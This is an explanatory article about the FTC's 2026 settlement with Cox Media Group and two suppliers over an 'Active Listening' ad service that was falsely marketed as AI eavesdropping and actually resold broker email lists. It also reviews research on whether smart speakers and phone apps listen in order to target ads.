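# The FTC's settlement with Cox Media Group over "Active Listening" advertising

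## The companies, the service and how the case came about

On 26 August 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued final orders against three companies that had sold local businesses an advertising service called Active Listening. The companies described the service as artificial intelligence (AI) that could identify likely buyers from conversations near phones, televisions and smart speakers. The FTC alleges that the service used no voice data, whether recordings or transcripts. The agency says the companies bought lists of email addresses from data brokers, which collect and sell information about people they usually don't deal with directly, and resold the lists at a markup. CMG Media Corporation, a broadcaster that does business as Cox Media Group (CMG), must pay $880,000. Its suppliers, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, must pay $25,000 each. The FTC intends to use the total of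 $930,000 to refund CMG's customers. The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) reported that the orders run for 20 years. The three companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

### The FTC and its consent orders

The FTC enforces federal consumer protection law and shares enforcement of antitrust law. In consumer cases it relies mostly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Deception means a statement or omission likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. Unfairness means substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. In this case the FTC charged only deception, alleging that the companies misled the small businesses that paid for the advertising. According to the FTC, the service did not actually listen to people in their kitchens and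 cars.

A company under FTC investigation can settle by accepting a consent order, a binding order whose terms it has agreed to. The FTC's *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation, Agreement Containing Consent Order* describes the steps. Staff of the agency's Bureau of Consumer Protection investigate and draft a complaint, and the company and the staff then sign an agreement that settles it. By signing, CMG gave up its right to challenge the order in court and excused the FTC from stating findings of fact and conclusions of law. It also promised to follow the terms from the day it signed.

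The commissioners then vote on whether they have "reason to believe" that the company broke the law and whether to accept the agreement. If they accept it, the FTC places the papers on the public record for 30 days for public comment, after which the commissioners can make the order final or withdraw from the agreement. Comments occasionally have an effect. The FTC (2025) altered its order on the advertising group Omnicom's purchase of a rival, Interpublic, after a comment period. A final order has the force of law for the company's future conduct, and each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088, according to the FTC.

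No judge or jury weighs the evidence in this process, so the FTC's account of what Active Listening consisted of is an allegation. The three companies chose not to dispute it, although they had lawyers and an obvious interest in doing so. The complaints also quote sales coaching and ghost-written answers to sceptical customers, so the investigators evidently saw much more than the public web pages.

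### Who supplied whom

CMG, based in Atlanta, owns local television and radio stations and sells marketing services to small and medium-sized businesses in the same markets. It had 14 television stations and 52 radio stations, according to the entertainment trade paper Variety (Spangler, 2023). Its marketing division, CMG Local Solutions, sold Active Listening. The private-equity firm Apollo Global Management owns most of CMG, and Cox Enterprises, the parent of the cable operator Cox Communications, holds a minority stake.

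That shared name has caused confusion. Techdirt's *Cox Media Group Brags It Spies On Users With Device Microphones* attributed the service to the cable company and speculated about microphones in cable boxes. Cox Communications was not a party to the case.

CMG was an established reseller of online advertising well before Active Listening. In May 2022 it announced, in *CMG Named a 2022 Google Premier Partner* (2022), that Google had ranked its marketing division among its top partners for the eleventh year running. A year earlier, according to Radio Ink's *CMG Partners With Amazon* (2021), it had signed a deal that let its local advertisers buy display and streaming-television ads through Amazon's ad-buying system. These were ordinary commercial arrangements unrelated to microphones, but CMG's salespeople later mentioned Google and Amazon to prospective buyers.

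The two suppliers were far smaller. MindSift is a New Hampshire company with three founders, and 1010 Digital Works is a Wisconsin company with a single owner, Dmitriy Shteynbuk. The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026) describes Shteynbuk as the leader of both firms, but the FTC names him only as the owner of 1010 Digital Works and says that MindSift worked "in concert with" him and his company.

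The FTC alleges that MindSift and 1010 Digital Works sold Active Listening directly to small businesses and also supplied it to CMG on a white-label basis, meaning CMG sold it under its own name. The FTC's *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation, Complaint* describes CMG's deal as one with MindSift and does not mention 1010 Digital Works. The FTC's *In the Matter of 1010 Digital Works LLC, Complaint* alleges that 1010 wrote sales language for both CMG and MindSift.

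The FTC's documents differ slightly on who built the service. In its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* for the MindSift settlement, the agency wrote that MindSift "developed and operated" the service with both other companies, including CMG. In the complaints, the FTC describes CMG as a reseller. The second description fits better with the charges, since the FTC accused only the two suppliers of providing others with the means to deceive.

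### From a podcast to a leaked sales deck

Andy Galeshahi, one of MindSift's founders, was discussing the idea publicly before CMG took it up. In October 2022 he talked about the technology on *Real Business Roundtable*, a podcast of advice for entrepreneurs that he hosted with another founder. Most episodes had fewer than 50 views on YouTube when the technology news site 404 Media later came across them. According to 404 Media's *Company Brags About Using Smart Device Microphone Audio to Target Ads*, Galeshahi said that MindSift had obtained the technology through a long relationship with "a technology group", which he did not name. In another episode he said he pitched it by asking people whether they had ever talked about something and then seen an ad for it, and telling them, "We're the guys."

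Neither 404 Media nor the FTC has identified the technology group. 1010 Digital Works is an obvious candidate because it allegedly wrote MindSift's sales language, but nobody has confirmed this.

CMG began offering Active Listening in 2023. On 28 November of that year, its marketing division said in a blog post that the technology could detect relevant conversations through phones, televisions and other devices and give local advertisers a weekly list of people looking to buy what they sold. A companion web page was headlined "It's True. Your Devices Are Listening to You."

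The wider public learned of the service in mid-December 2023 from 404 Media's *Marketing Company Claims That It Actually Is Listening to Your Phone*. The report relied on CMG's web pages and the account of a marketing professional who had attended a sales call and afterwards got rid of every Amazon Echo speaker in the house. 404 Media suggested that an old popular suspicion "may finally be a reality in certain situations", but said it could not tell whether the capability was in use on any device, or how the audio would be gathered if it was. The site had established only that CMG made the claim, a distinction that many later retellings left out. CMG did not answer 404 Media's questions before publication, and neither did Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which CMG listed as partners.

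CMG took the pages down and on Friday 15 December issued a statement saying that its businesses "do not listen to any conversations" and saw only an aggregated, anonymized and encrypted data set from third parties. Most coverage treated this as a denial, which it was only as far as CMG's own conduct went. MediaPost's *Cox Media Group Claims It Can Target Ads Based On Conversations* quoted more of the statement, in which CMG still maintained that apps and devices collected advertising data "based on voice and other data" under terms their users had accepted, and that this data could then be sold on. CMG was thus attributing the listening to others further up the supply chain, much as Galeshahi had done on the podcast. If the FTC is right that the service used no voice data in any form, the statement was also misleading.

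MindSift was meanwhile deleting its own pages. It had told visitors on one page that their devices were listening to them, ending the sentence with a smiley face, and had claimed on another to analyse microphone data from millions of devices.

The FTC alleges that CMG kept making the same claims in presentations to customers until mid-2024, about half a year after it had said that it regretted "any confusion". One of those presentations leaked, and 404 Media published it in August 2024 in *Here’s the Pitch Deck for ‘Active Listening’ Ad Targeting*. CMG had sent the slides to at least one company it hoped to win as a client. In the slides, which opened with "the power of voice", CMG said that smart devices captured people's intentions by listening to their conversations. It named Facebook, Google, Amazon and Microsoft's search engine Bing as partners. The service was already defunct when the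 deck was published, according to the research firm EMARKETER's *‘Active Listening’ pitch deck prompts questions about ad targeting and privacy*.

### The platforms and the senator

This time the technology companies responded. Google took the strongest action, removing CMG from its Partners Program after a review. CMG had held top status in the program two years before. Google did not say it had found any eavesdropping, but told 404 Media that advertisers must obey the law and Google's advertising policies.

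Amazon told 404 Media that its advertising business "has never worked with CMG on this program", in a statement that the forum user noodlejetski copied into an online discussion of the leak. Microsoft also said it was not involved, according to one republished account, *Google & Facebook partner admits it can listen to device microphone*.

Meta, which owns Facebook, told the technology site Gizmodo that the deck listed it as a general marketing partner, not as a participant in the listening program, RTTNews reported. Meta also opened its own inquiry, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *The company, which cooperates with Facebook, Google, and Amazon, is listening* (2024). Meta's explanation is plausible because any agency that places ads on Facebook can call Facebook a partner, and CMG's deals with Google and Amazon were ordinary ones of the same kind. The companies had a strong interest in denying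 involvement, but their denials are consistent with the FTC's later allegation that no smart device sent voice data to the service.

By then the story had reached the tabloids and, through them, Congress. On 24 September 2024 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wrote to the heads of CMG, Google and Meta. *Blackburn Probes Big Tech Platforms After Cox Media Group Admits It Listens* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2024) presents the listening as something CMG had admitted. Relying on the New York Post, Blackburn wrote that the slides had been presented to investors and that Google and Meta were CMG's clients. 404 Media, which had obtained the slides, described them as a sales pitch to a prospective customer in which CMG named the platforms as partners. The difference matters because a boast in a sales pitch is weaker evidence than an admission to investors, who can sue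 over false statements.

In the letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn (2024) asked whether the company had known about the software before the Post's article of 3 September, whether anyone had used it on Meta's platforms and on how many people, and whether Meta meant to end its contracts with CMG. Blackburn set a deadline of 8 October. She also quoted Meta's statement to the Post that it "does not use your phone's microphone for ads", and said this did not do enough to dispel long-held suspicions.

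Nearly all the critics of Active Listening in 2023 and 2024 objected to it as surveillance, though a few doubted that it worked. Techdirt wondered whether CMG was exaggerating what it could do in order to win business, which is close to what the FTC later alleged.

### The settlements

The FTC announced the proposed settlements on 21 May 2026, in three complaints, each with its own agreement. It alleged that the service, despite its name, consisted of buying email lists, that the lists reached well beyond the local areas customers had asked for, and that nobody had opted in to the use of their voice. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims* (2026) highlighted the FTC's statement in the announcement that the companies would have broken the law even if the service had worked. CMG blamed a vendor's marketing materials and said that it was glad the matter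 was resolved and that it no longer offered the products.

The commission voted 2–0 to accept the agreements, with three of its five seats vacant. It received two comments during the comment period. The FTC (2026) told one of the commenters, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, that it would issue the orders against MindSift and 1010 Digital Works without changes. The same two commissioners gave all three orders final approval, and the agency announced the approval on 27 August.

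The Desk reported that CMG had by then given the FTC the customer details needed to send refunds. As of early December 2026, there were no reports of those customers receiving refunds, or of private lawsuits over the service. Neither The Desk's nor PPC Land's coverage of the final orders mentioned any action by a state.

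## What customers were promised and what they received

CMG sold Active Listening as a way to reach people before they searched for anything online. Its website listed remarks that CMG said the service could catch, and 404 Media copied them before the pages disappeared. They included "Do I see mold on the ceiling?" and "A mini van would be perfect for us", and others mentioned a failing air conditioner and a mortgage rate. People say such things at home, often well before they call a contractor or visit a dealer, so a local business that heard about them first would have had an advantage over its competitors.

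### The process as CMG described it

*How Voice Data Works and How You Can Use It*, a post on CMG's blog (Wenokur, 2023), lists seven steps in the process. The first three are ordinary work for an online advertising agency. CMG uses the customer's records of past clients to build profiles of typical buyers. It picks keywords that match the kind of buyer the customer wants. It then puts a tracking pixel, a small piece of code that records visits, on the customer's website.

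CMG claimed that in the fourth step, a machine learning algorithm identifies "what relevant conversations to tune into and when". In the remaining steps, AI reviews the past behaviour of each person it has detected, and CMG adds those people to a list it uses to target ads. The ads could run on streaming television and audio, websites, social media, YouTube, and Google and Bing search.

According to the FTC's *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*, CMG coached its salespeople to tell prospective buyers that when a microphone "picks up spoken keywords/phrases", an AI algorithm qualifies the speaker and adds them to a list. CMG also asked customers, "Where do you want us to listen?"

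The suppliers ghost-wrote an explanation for CMG to give customers of how a remark at home could lead to an ad on a particular person's phone. The FTC's *In the Matter of MindSift LLC* quotes it at length. The suppliers' algorithm supposedly used a personal identifier, "most commonly an email address", to connect speech picked up by household devices with the same person's searches and with records from data providers and publishers, and then predicted how close the person was to buying. The result was a custom audience list, a list of identifiers that an advertiser uploads to a platform such as Facebook or Google so that the platform can show ads to the matching accounts.

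This explanation is inconsistent with another claim in the script, that the behaviours were "unmatched to a user" when the supplier acquired them. An algorithm could not match a recording of someone worrying about a ceiling with an email address unless the recording came with an identifier, in which case somebody had already tied it to a person. CMG's public statement about aggregated data has a similar problem, because aggregated data consists of totals, and nobody can reach an individual by uploading a total to Facebook.

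The promised timing was inconsistent too. Wenokur wrote that a business would know "exactly when someone is in the market" in real time. In the same post he offered a weekly list of these people, and a few paragraphs later he described a list that CMG updated monthly, by which time a homeowner with a leaking ceiling would probably have hired someone.

### Sources, percentages and prices

PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) attributes the Active Listening pitch's success with small businesses partly to its detail and specific percentages. In the leaked *CMG Pitch Deck on Voice-Data Advertising 'Active Listening'*, Cox Media Group claimed to collect voice and behavioural data from "470+ sources". The FTC quotes a higher figure from CMG's coaching of its staff, 570 sources, with Alexa, Google, OpenTable and Samsung as examples. The agency does not explain the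 difference.

OpenTable, a restaurant-booking service, is an unlikely source of overheard conversations about mould. CMG probably listed it because the company treated microphone permission as evidence of listening. As proof, its employees told customers that "almost every app" asks for microphone access, as do new televisions. But an app with microphone access doesn't necessarily record anything, let alone send recordings to an advertising firm.

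The sales script also described voice as "40%-50% of behavior volumes we consume". CMG claimed in the deck that its technology analysed more than 1.9 trillion behaviours a day. If both figures referred to the same data, the service would have processed between 760 and 950 billion voice-related behaviours a day, or roughly 100 for every person on Earth. Neither document defines a "behavior", so this calculation is only a rough check, but it might have led a buyer to ask more about the figures.

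Some readers of the deck were suspicious well before the FTC acted. Willison (2024), in *In Leak, Facebook Partner Brags About Listening to Your Phone’s Microphone*, pointed to the last two slides, where CMG described uploading past customer data, choosing keywords, setting up a tracking pixel and collecting behaviour from "hundreds of popular websites". Willison observed that every ad-targeting platform works this way. He guessed that CMG's marketers had coined "active listening" as a fancy name for ordinary targeting, then got carried away by the metaphor and added slides about voice.

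The first half of that guess fits the FTC's later account well, but the second half is harder to accept now that the complaints are public. Enthusiasm for a metaphor does not explain a specific figure for voice's share of the data. If the FTC is right that there was no voice data, somebody made that figure up. CMG's salespeople may still have believed it, since it appears in the answers that the suppliers wrote for them.

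CMG charged $100 a day for a territory with a 10-mile radius and $200 a day for one with a 20-mile radius, with new data "pulled weekly". The larger territory covered four times the area, so it cost half as much per square mile. Wenokur also offered regional, state and national coverage, and urged businesses to claim an "exclusive territory" before their competitors did.

The pricing slide refers to "weekly data sets", which suggests that the fee covered the list and that customers paid separately for the ads. CMG did not state this explicitly in the deck.

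### What the FTC says customers received

According to the FTC, CMG used no voice data and did not use AI to detect relevant conversations. The agency describes Active Listening as "nothing more than consumer email list buying", a common practice in which data brokers sell the email addresses of people "presumed to have particular interests or demographic characteristics".

In its analysis of the settlement with 1010 Digital Works, one of the suppliers, the FTC describes the company's business as "marketing and data brokering services". The agency's announcement of the settlements refers to lists obtained from "other data brokers". A list could therefore have passed from an outside broker through one or both suppliers to CMG and then to a local business, with each company adding a margin. The FTC has not published the payments between them, so this is only a likely route.

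In 2023, CMG told Search Engine Land (*Marketing giant ‘admits it listens to your conversations to sell targeted ads’*) that some of its tools relied on app users' data, "packaged and resold". Apart from the claims about microphones, this was a fairly accurate description of what customers were getting.

If the FTC's account is right, the promise of an exclusive territory also looks doubtful. CMG could refuse to sell the same area to a second roofing company, but it could not stop that company from buying similar addresses from a broker. The FTC's charges did not cover the exclusivity promise.

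### How brokers compile lists

Data brokers can sort people by interest without listening to their conversations. The FTC (2014) found that brokers gathered information from purchases, social media activity, warranty registrations, magazine subscriptions and other sources, largely without people's knowledge. One broker held information on more than 1.4 billion consumer transactions, and another added over three billion data points to its database every month. In a separate investigation, the majority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee also listed government records and data bought or licensed from others as sources.

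The data broker market has stayed large. Sherman (2021), in *Data Brokers and Sensitive Data on U.S. Individuals*, surveyed ten brokers and found that all of them openly advertised data on millions of Americans, often with thousands of attributes per person on subjects such as travel, banking and health care.

Suppose a woman in Orlando buys a house, registers the warranty on a ladder and subscribes to a home-improvement magazine. The house sale is a public record, and a broker may get her email address from the other two transactions. The broker can combine the three records and sell her email address in a category such as "home improvement". The broker can reasonably guess that the subject interests her, but can't tell from these records whether her roof leaks.

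### How a platform finds the person behind an email address

The next step in the pitch, in which Facebook or Google recognises the people on the list, is real and routine. It relies on hashing, a calculation that turns text into a code. The same text always produces the same code, and nobody can reverse the calculation to recover the text.

Google's *About Customer Match match rates* explains that hashing converts the advertiser's email addresses into codes, which Google compares with the codes for its own users' accounts. Google does not receive the addresses themselves. When two codes match, Google adds the account to the advertiser's audience, according to its *About the customer matching process*. Google can also match people by name and postal address.

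Facebook's system works in much the same way. Meta's *Ads and Commerce* lists phone numbers, dates of birth and phone advertising identifiers, as well as email addresses, among the details an advertiser can use.

Hashing protects addresses in transit, but it does not make people anonymous. PPC Land notes that the FTC warned companies about this in July 2024. Anyone who already has an email address can hash it and look for the resulting code in a list, which is how the platforms find their users. When CMG described an audience list as "encrypted," it may have meant hashed, in which case it was still a list of individuals.

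Google and Meta both describe these tools as a way for businesses to reach people they already deal with. Google gives newsletter subscribers and past buyers as examples. But the calculation works equally well on strangers' addresses, because the code doesn't show where an address came from.

In their sales script, the suppliers told doubtful customers that they would receive "additional validation" when Facebook or Google matched the people on the list. A customer could upload the list and see the platform match many of the people on it. But a match shows only that an address belongs to somebody with an account, and any list of working email addresses would produce matches. Google cautions that a high match rate "doesn't guarantee your lists' performance". The suppliers also presented a match as confirmation that people had opted in, which the FTC disputes separately.

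CMG still sells a service that follows the same sequence. In CMG Local Solutions' *2026 AIM Data Elevator Pitch* (2026), the company offers to collect signals from more than 350 sources, match them to real people and upload the resulting audience to advertising platforms. Its example is a likely home buyer who has browsed Homes.com, used the Zillow app, visited an estate agent's office, clicked on an ad and read an article for first-time buyers. The pitch does not mention microphones, and the FTC has made no allegation about this product. The resemblance shows that CMG would have had to change little of its Active Listening presentation to describe a conventional service.

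### Names from across the country

CMG also promised that the lists would contain people from an area the customer chose, such as a 10-mile radius around Orlando. The FTC alleges that they contained people from all over the United States and that "only a fraction" lived near the customer.

The complaints concern the lists, but the FTC's announcement also said that the service did not accurately place ads in the locations customers wanted. The difference affects how much money customers wasted. Facebook and Google let an advertiser restrict a campaign to a particular area, whatever list it uses. An Orlando business that used this restriction would not have paid for ads in Oregon, but its audience would have shrunk to the few people on the list who lived nearby. If it did not use the restriction, most of its advertising money would have gone to people who could never become customers. The FTC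 has not published campaign records showing how often each of these happened.

A business might have had trouble spotting the problem. If CMG supplied the list only as hashed codes, the customer could not read the email addresses, and even a readable address seldom reveals where its owner lives. The tracking pixel would have recorded visits to the customer's website, including some from people who had seen the ads, so the campaign could have appeared to be working.

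### An example: a roofing firm in Orlando

Suppose a roofing firm buys the 10-mile territory around Orlando for 30 days. At the price in CMG's deck, it would pay $3,000, plus any separate charge for ads. The territory is an example from the FTC's complaints. The numbers marked as illustrative in the table are invented.

| | What the firm expects | What it gets, if the FTC is right |
|---|---|---|
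| Price for 30 days | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Why a person is on the list | The person talked about needing a roofer near a smart device | A broker presumes that the person has a relevant interest |
| Email addresses supplied (illustrative) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Accounts matched, at 50% (illustrative) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Matched accounts within 10 miles (illustrative) | 1,000 | 100 |
| Price per local account (from the illustrative figures) | $3 | $30 |

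The last two rows assume that one matched account in ten is local, but the FTC's phrase "only a fraction" is consistent with many other values. If a third of the accounts were local, the firm would pay $9 for each local account, and if one in fifty were, it would pay $150. If one in ten were local and the firm also spent $1,000 on ads, spread evenly over all the matched accounts with no geographic restriction, $900 would go to ads for people outside its territory.

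The absence of voice data makes the list even less useful to the firm. If a roof lasts 20 years, about one homeowner in 240 replaces a roof in any given month. The firm thought it was buying a list of 1,000 local people who had all just talked about needing a roofer. If the list instead held 1,000 local homeowners with no special need for one, about four of them would be replacing a roof that month. If it held only 100 local homeowners, the expected number would be less than one.

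A broker's list might do somewhat better than this, because people interested in home improvement are presumably more likely than average to be planning work on a house. Such email lists have some value, but the firm could have bought one from a broker without paying CMG's markup.

### What is not public

The FTC has not said how many businesses bought Active Listening, how much they spent in total, how large the markup was or which brokers supplied the addresses. Wenokur told readers of CMG's blog that the return on investment was "already impressive", but he gave no figures, and no customer's results are publicly known.

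The $930,000 in settlement money gives a rough sense of how much was sold. At the price in the deck, it would buy 310 months of a 10-mile territory, enough for about 50 businesses to have one for six months each. Actual sales could have been much higher or lower, since customers may have negotiated other prices and the FTC has not said what share of their spending the refunds will cover.

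## Do phones and smart speakers listen in order to target ads?

The FTC's allegations concern one service, but the belief that phones eavesdrop for advertisers is much older and very common. 101.5 The Vibe's *70% of Americans think their phone is listening to their conversations* (2026) takes its headline figure from Vibe, a separate company that sells advertising. The article explains that ads rely on people's behaviour, not on audio. CMG owns 101.5 The Vibe, and less than three years earlier it was telling businesses the opposite.

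An advertising company's figure is weak evidence for an exact percentage. Still, a lawyer at Frankfurt Kurnit wrote after the settlements that new acquaintances ask about phones listening to them more than about anything else. The lawyer partly blamed technology companies for marketing themselves as all-knowing for two decades.

CMG's pitch drew on this belief by conflating four practices. There is good evidence for the first three. Voice assistants listen for a wake word, a phrase such as "Hey Siri" that activates them. They sometimes record people by accident, and companies use the commands people deliberately give them to target ads. The fourth practice, which CMG was selling, is the continuous capture of ordinary conversation for advertising, and there is very little evidence that anyone does that.

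### Listening for a wake word

A smart speaker keeps its microphone on all the time. A small program on the device compares the last moment or two of sound with the sound pattern of the wake word. If they don't match, the device discards the audio and checks the next moment. If they do, the speaker lights up and starts sending audio to the company's servers, where much larger programs work out what the person wants. *PowerCut and Obfuscator* (2018), a study of privacy devices for smart speakers, presents this as the ideal, in which only the commands after a wake word leave the home.

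Companies now use their own servers to process more of what people say after the wake word. According to the consumer technology site Comparitech, Amazon removed the option of processing Alexa requests on the device in March 2025, and most Google speakers with the newer Gemini assistant send almost everything beyond the wake word to the cloud. Neither change affects what happens before the device detects its wake word.

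A wake-word detector would be a poor tool for eavesdropping because it recognises only a phrase or two, not a remark about a mouldy ceiling. To pick that out, a company would have to run general speech recognition on the device all day or send the sound elsewhere for analysis. Both are possible, but even with heavy compression, an hour of speech comes to about 7 megabytes, which a researcher watching a home network could notice. A transcript of the same hour would take up less than 50 kilobytes and would be much easier to hide.

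The owner also has to trust software that few people can inspect. *PowerCut and Obfuscator* warns that an attacker who took over a speaker's software could turn the speaker into a listening device, and a manufacturer could in principle do the same with an update. An always-on microphone makes eavesdropping possible, but it is not evidence that it happens.

### Recordings made by accident

Wake-word detectors make mistakes. Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues found in *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020) that "I'm sorry" can sound enough like "Hey Siri" to wake an Apple speaker. The researchers, at Northeastern University in Boston and Imperial College London, put up to seven smart speakers in a sound-insulated cabinet and played them 134 hours of television, including *The Office* and *Narcos*, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. To detect activations, they filmed the speakers' lights,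 recorded their network traffic, and checked the logs of recordings that Amazon and Google provide to users.

The researchers found no evidence of constant recording. Across all the shows, the speakers that activated by mistake most often did so about 0.4 times an hour. The higher figure in the paper's abstract, 0.95 an hour, is the rate for one speaker, a Google Home Mini, during one series, *The West Wing*. Most mistaken activations were brief, although a tenth of those on Apple's HomePod lasted at least 10 seconds. Almost every time a speaker lit up, it also sent audio to the cloud.

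If a family talks near a HomePod for four hours a day, the speaker would wake by mistake once or twice a day at the rate in the study, typically for a few seconds. This is a privacy problem, since ten seconds is long enough to catch a diagnosis or part of a quarrel. But the recordings would be nearly useless for advertising, because they would cover only a few seconds out of four hours and would be triggered by words that sounded like "Hey Siri", regardless of what the family was thinking of buying.

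Owners could not always check what their speakers had recorded. Dubois and colleagues found that Amazon's and Google's logs matched what they had observed, but neither Apple nor Microsoft let users see the recordings on its servers. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), which used light sensors to test 11 speakers, also noted that some companies' logs leave out times when a device wakes without contacting the cloud.

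In their full paper, Dubois and colleagues mention a much worse failure, a bug that made the Google Home Mini send audio to Google's servers continuously. It shows that an ordinary consumer speaker is physically able to do what CMG described, though this one sent the audio by mistake and not to target ads.

### The lawsuits over Siri and Google Assistant

Accidental recordings have led to two large settlements. The Apple case, *Lopez v. Apple*, dates from July 2019, when the *Guardian* published an anonymous subcontractor's allegations. The subcontractor listened to Siri recordings and judged whether the assistant should have activated. According to Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?*, the subcontractor said that accidental activations routinely captured sensitive audio. The plaintiffs also complained about advertising. In one of their examples, a conversation with a doctor about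 a surgical procedure was followed by an ad for the same treatment.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Apple apologised in 2019 but denied passing recordings to advertisers. Apple agreed to a $95 million settlement, which a federal judge gave final approval in 2025, according to *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million* by Lowey, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. Apple also agreed to delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019.

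The advertising claim was more central in the Google case. Smartphone users alleged that Google Assistant had illegally recorded their private conversations and that Google had used those conversations to target ads. Google agreed to pay $68 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). The settlement needed a judge's approval when lawyers filed it in January 2026.

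Because Apple and Google both settled, no court decided whether the advertising claims were true, and neither settlement's payment terms require claimants to show that an ad followed a conversation. Apple customers could claim up to $20 for each device that activated by mistake during a private conversation, for up to five devices, according to *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit*. Under Google's settlement, claimants earn points if they bought a Google-made device or if their recordings were passed to an outside review company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Agrees to Pay $68 Million Over Device Recordings Suit* (2026).

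This doesn't prove that the advertising claims were false. Lawyers may well omit the hardest point to prove from a payment formula, and companies sometimes settle weak cases to avoid the cost of a trial. But the settlements are much better evidence of accidental recording, and of strangers hearing the recordings, than of targeted advertising. They add little about advertising beyond the plaintiffs' own stories.

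### Ads based on deliberate commands

Companies do use what people deliberately tell a voice assistant. The clearest evidence comes from Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*. They set up nine Amazon Echo speakers, each with its own Amazon account and a single interest, such as fashion, pets or dating. They installed the 50 most-reviewed skills (Amazon's name for voice apps) in that category on each speaker and used a computer voice to give the skills sample commands. A tenth Echo, the control, had no skills and received no commands.

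The researchers then visited popular websites while logged in to each account. Many sites auction their ad space automatically while the page loads, and on some of them the bids are visible in the visitor's browser. Advertisers often bid more when they know something about a visitor, so higher bids suggest that they have received information about that visitor.

Installing the skills made no clear difference to the bids, but after the Echos had received commands, six of the nine accounts drew significantly higher bids than the control. The median bid for the pets account was about five times the control's. Amazon's files listed fashion and beauty among the interests of the fashion account, but the company returned no interests for six of the nine accounts. An ad for a dehumidifier appeared seven times, only to the health and fitness account, which had a skill for checking air quality.

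The study's figure of bids up to 30 times higher compares the highest bids for the health and fitness account with the control account's average bid. The overall difference between those two accounts was not statistically significant. The result for the other six accounts is more reliable, though less dramatic.

Iqbal and colleagues also wrote that Amazon did not use the voice recordings themselves to target ads, although it had patented the idea. Their results suggest that Amazon targeted ads using at least the record of which skills a person had used. This is similar to a shopping site targeting ads based on the searches a person types.

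Later work supports this comparison. *Echoes of Privacy* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) describes 1,171 experiments over 20 months with the Amazon, Google and Apple assistants. When the researchers gave Alexa shopping-related commands, Amazon always added advertising interests to the account after about eight days, but it never did so when they asked general questions. Google assigned only demographic labels, and Apple assigned none.

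The researchers could see only the labels the companies disclose, so hidden profiles remain possible. But if Apple built no visible profile from what people deliberately said to Siri, it seems unlikely to have built one from a few seconds of accidental recording. The eight-day delay is also hard to reconcile with the common story of an ad that appears within minutes of a conversation.

Google may learn something from the voice itself. Ma and Chen (2024), in *From Speech to Data*, created accounts with particular browsing habits, then spoke to Google speakers in voices that did not match the kind of person the browsing suggested. Their commands revealed no interests. In some cases, Google changed its guesses in up to five of the eight categories that it reports using to customise ads. This is more intrusive than using the contents of a spoken shopping list, but it still began with a person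 addressing the speaker.

### The search for eavesdropping apps

Smart speakers are easier to study than phones, because a phone can run any of millions of apps. *Panoptispy* (Pan, Ren and colleagues, 2018) is the largest test of phone apps. The team, mostly at Northeastern University, collected 17,260 Android apps from Google's store and three Chinese ones, and examined their code and the permissions they requested. They then ran 9,100 of the apps on real phones, using a program that tapped and swiped at random for up to 16 minutes per app. The researchers recorded everything each app sent over the internet and searched it for sound, pictures and video.

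No app sent any audio. Twenty-one sent images or video, and the researchers classed 12 of these as leaks because the user would not have expected the transfer or because the app sent the file unencrypted. One of the 12, the delivery app GoPuff, began recording its own screen as soon as the user opened it and sent the video to an analytics company. The video included a customer's ZIP code. Android did not require permission for an app to record its own screen. Such a video could show an advertiser what a person searched for and nearly bought, which is probably more useful than hours of household conversation.

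Only 43.8% of the apps in the study's sample asked for microphone access, far fewer than the "almost every app" that CMG claimed. The share among all apps was probably even lower, since the researchers had picked about half of the sample from apps that asked for the camera or the microphone. The apps date from several years before CMG's pitch, so the study doesn't directly refute the claim.

Pan and colleagues acknowledged that their study could have missed some eavesdropping. They did not examine what apps do in the background, where an eavesdropping app would be expected to operate. They tested no iPhones, and because they used random taps to operate the apps, they could not log in to accounts. Most importantly, they could not detect speech that an app had already turned into text. Two voice assistants in their tests, Hound and Robin, transcribed speech on the phone and uploaded only the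 words.

As a safeguard, the team checked all unusually large transfers, those of at least 100 kilobytes, and found no hidden recordings. This makes hidden audio less likely but is weak evidence against transmitted text. The television dialogue that Dubois and colleagues used averaged about 7,900 words an hour, so a transcript of a full hour would fit in 50 kilobytes.

Transcription has become common since then. *DiDOTS* (2024), a study of how to disguise signs of dementia in speech transcripts, reports that many popular Android apps collect audio, most of those turn speech into text, and few mention this in their public descriptions. Most presumably do it for an ordinary feature such as voice search. But looking for audio files alone can't settle the question, because an app may have turned the speech into text.

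The researchers drew cautious conclusions. On The CyberWire's podcast *Research Saturday 9.15.18* (2018), Christo Wilson, one of the team, called the suspicion about phones "probably a rational fear" given how many sensors phones have and how much data companies collect. In NBC Boston's *Are Phone Apps Spying on Us?*, his colleague David Choffnes called the findings a "conservative underestimate", but he was talking about leaks in general, most of which involved pictures and screens.

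Since 2018, Apple and Google have updated their phone software to show a small on-screen indicator when an app uses the microphone, so it would now be harder for an ordinary app to record people unnoticed.

### From one fake service to all the others

Folgner (2026) wrote in *Cox Media Group told advertisers it was listening to you* that Active Listening "never collected a second of audio". That is true if the FTC is right, but the agency's complaints concern what three companies sold. They are not a technical survey of phones, televisions or speakers, so they can't show that no other company misuses a microphone.

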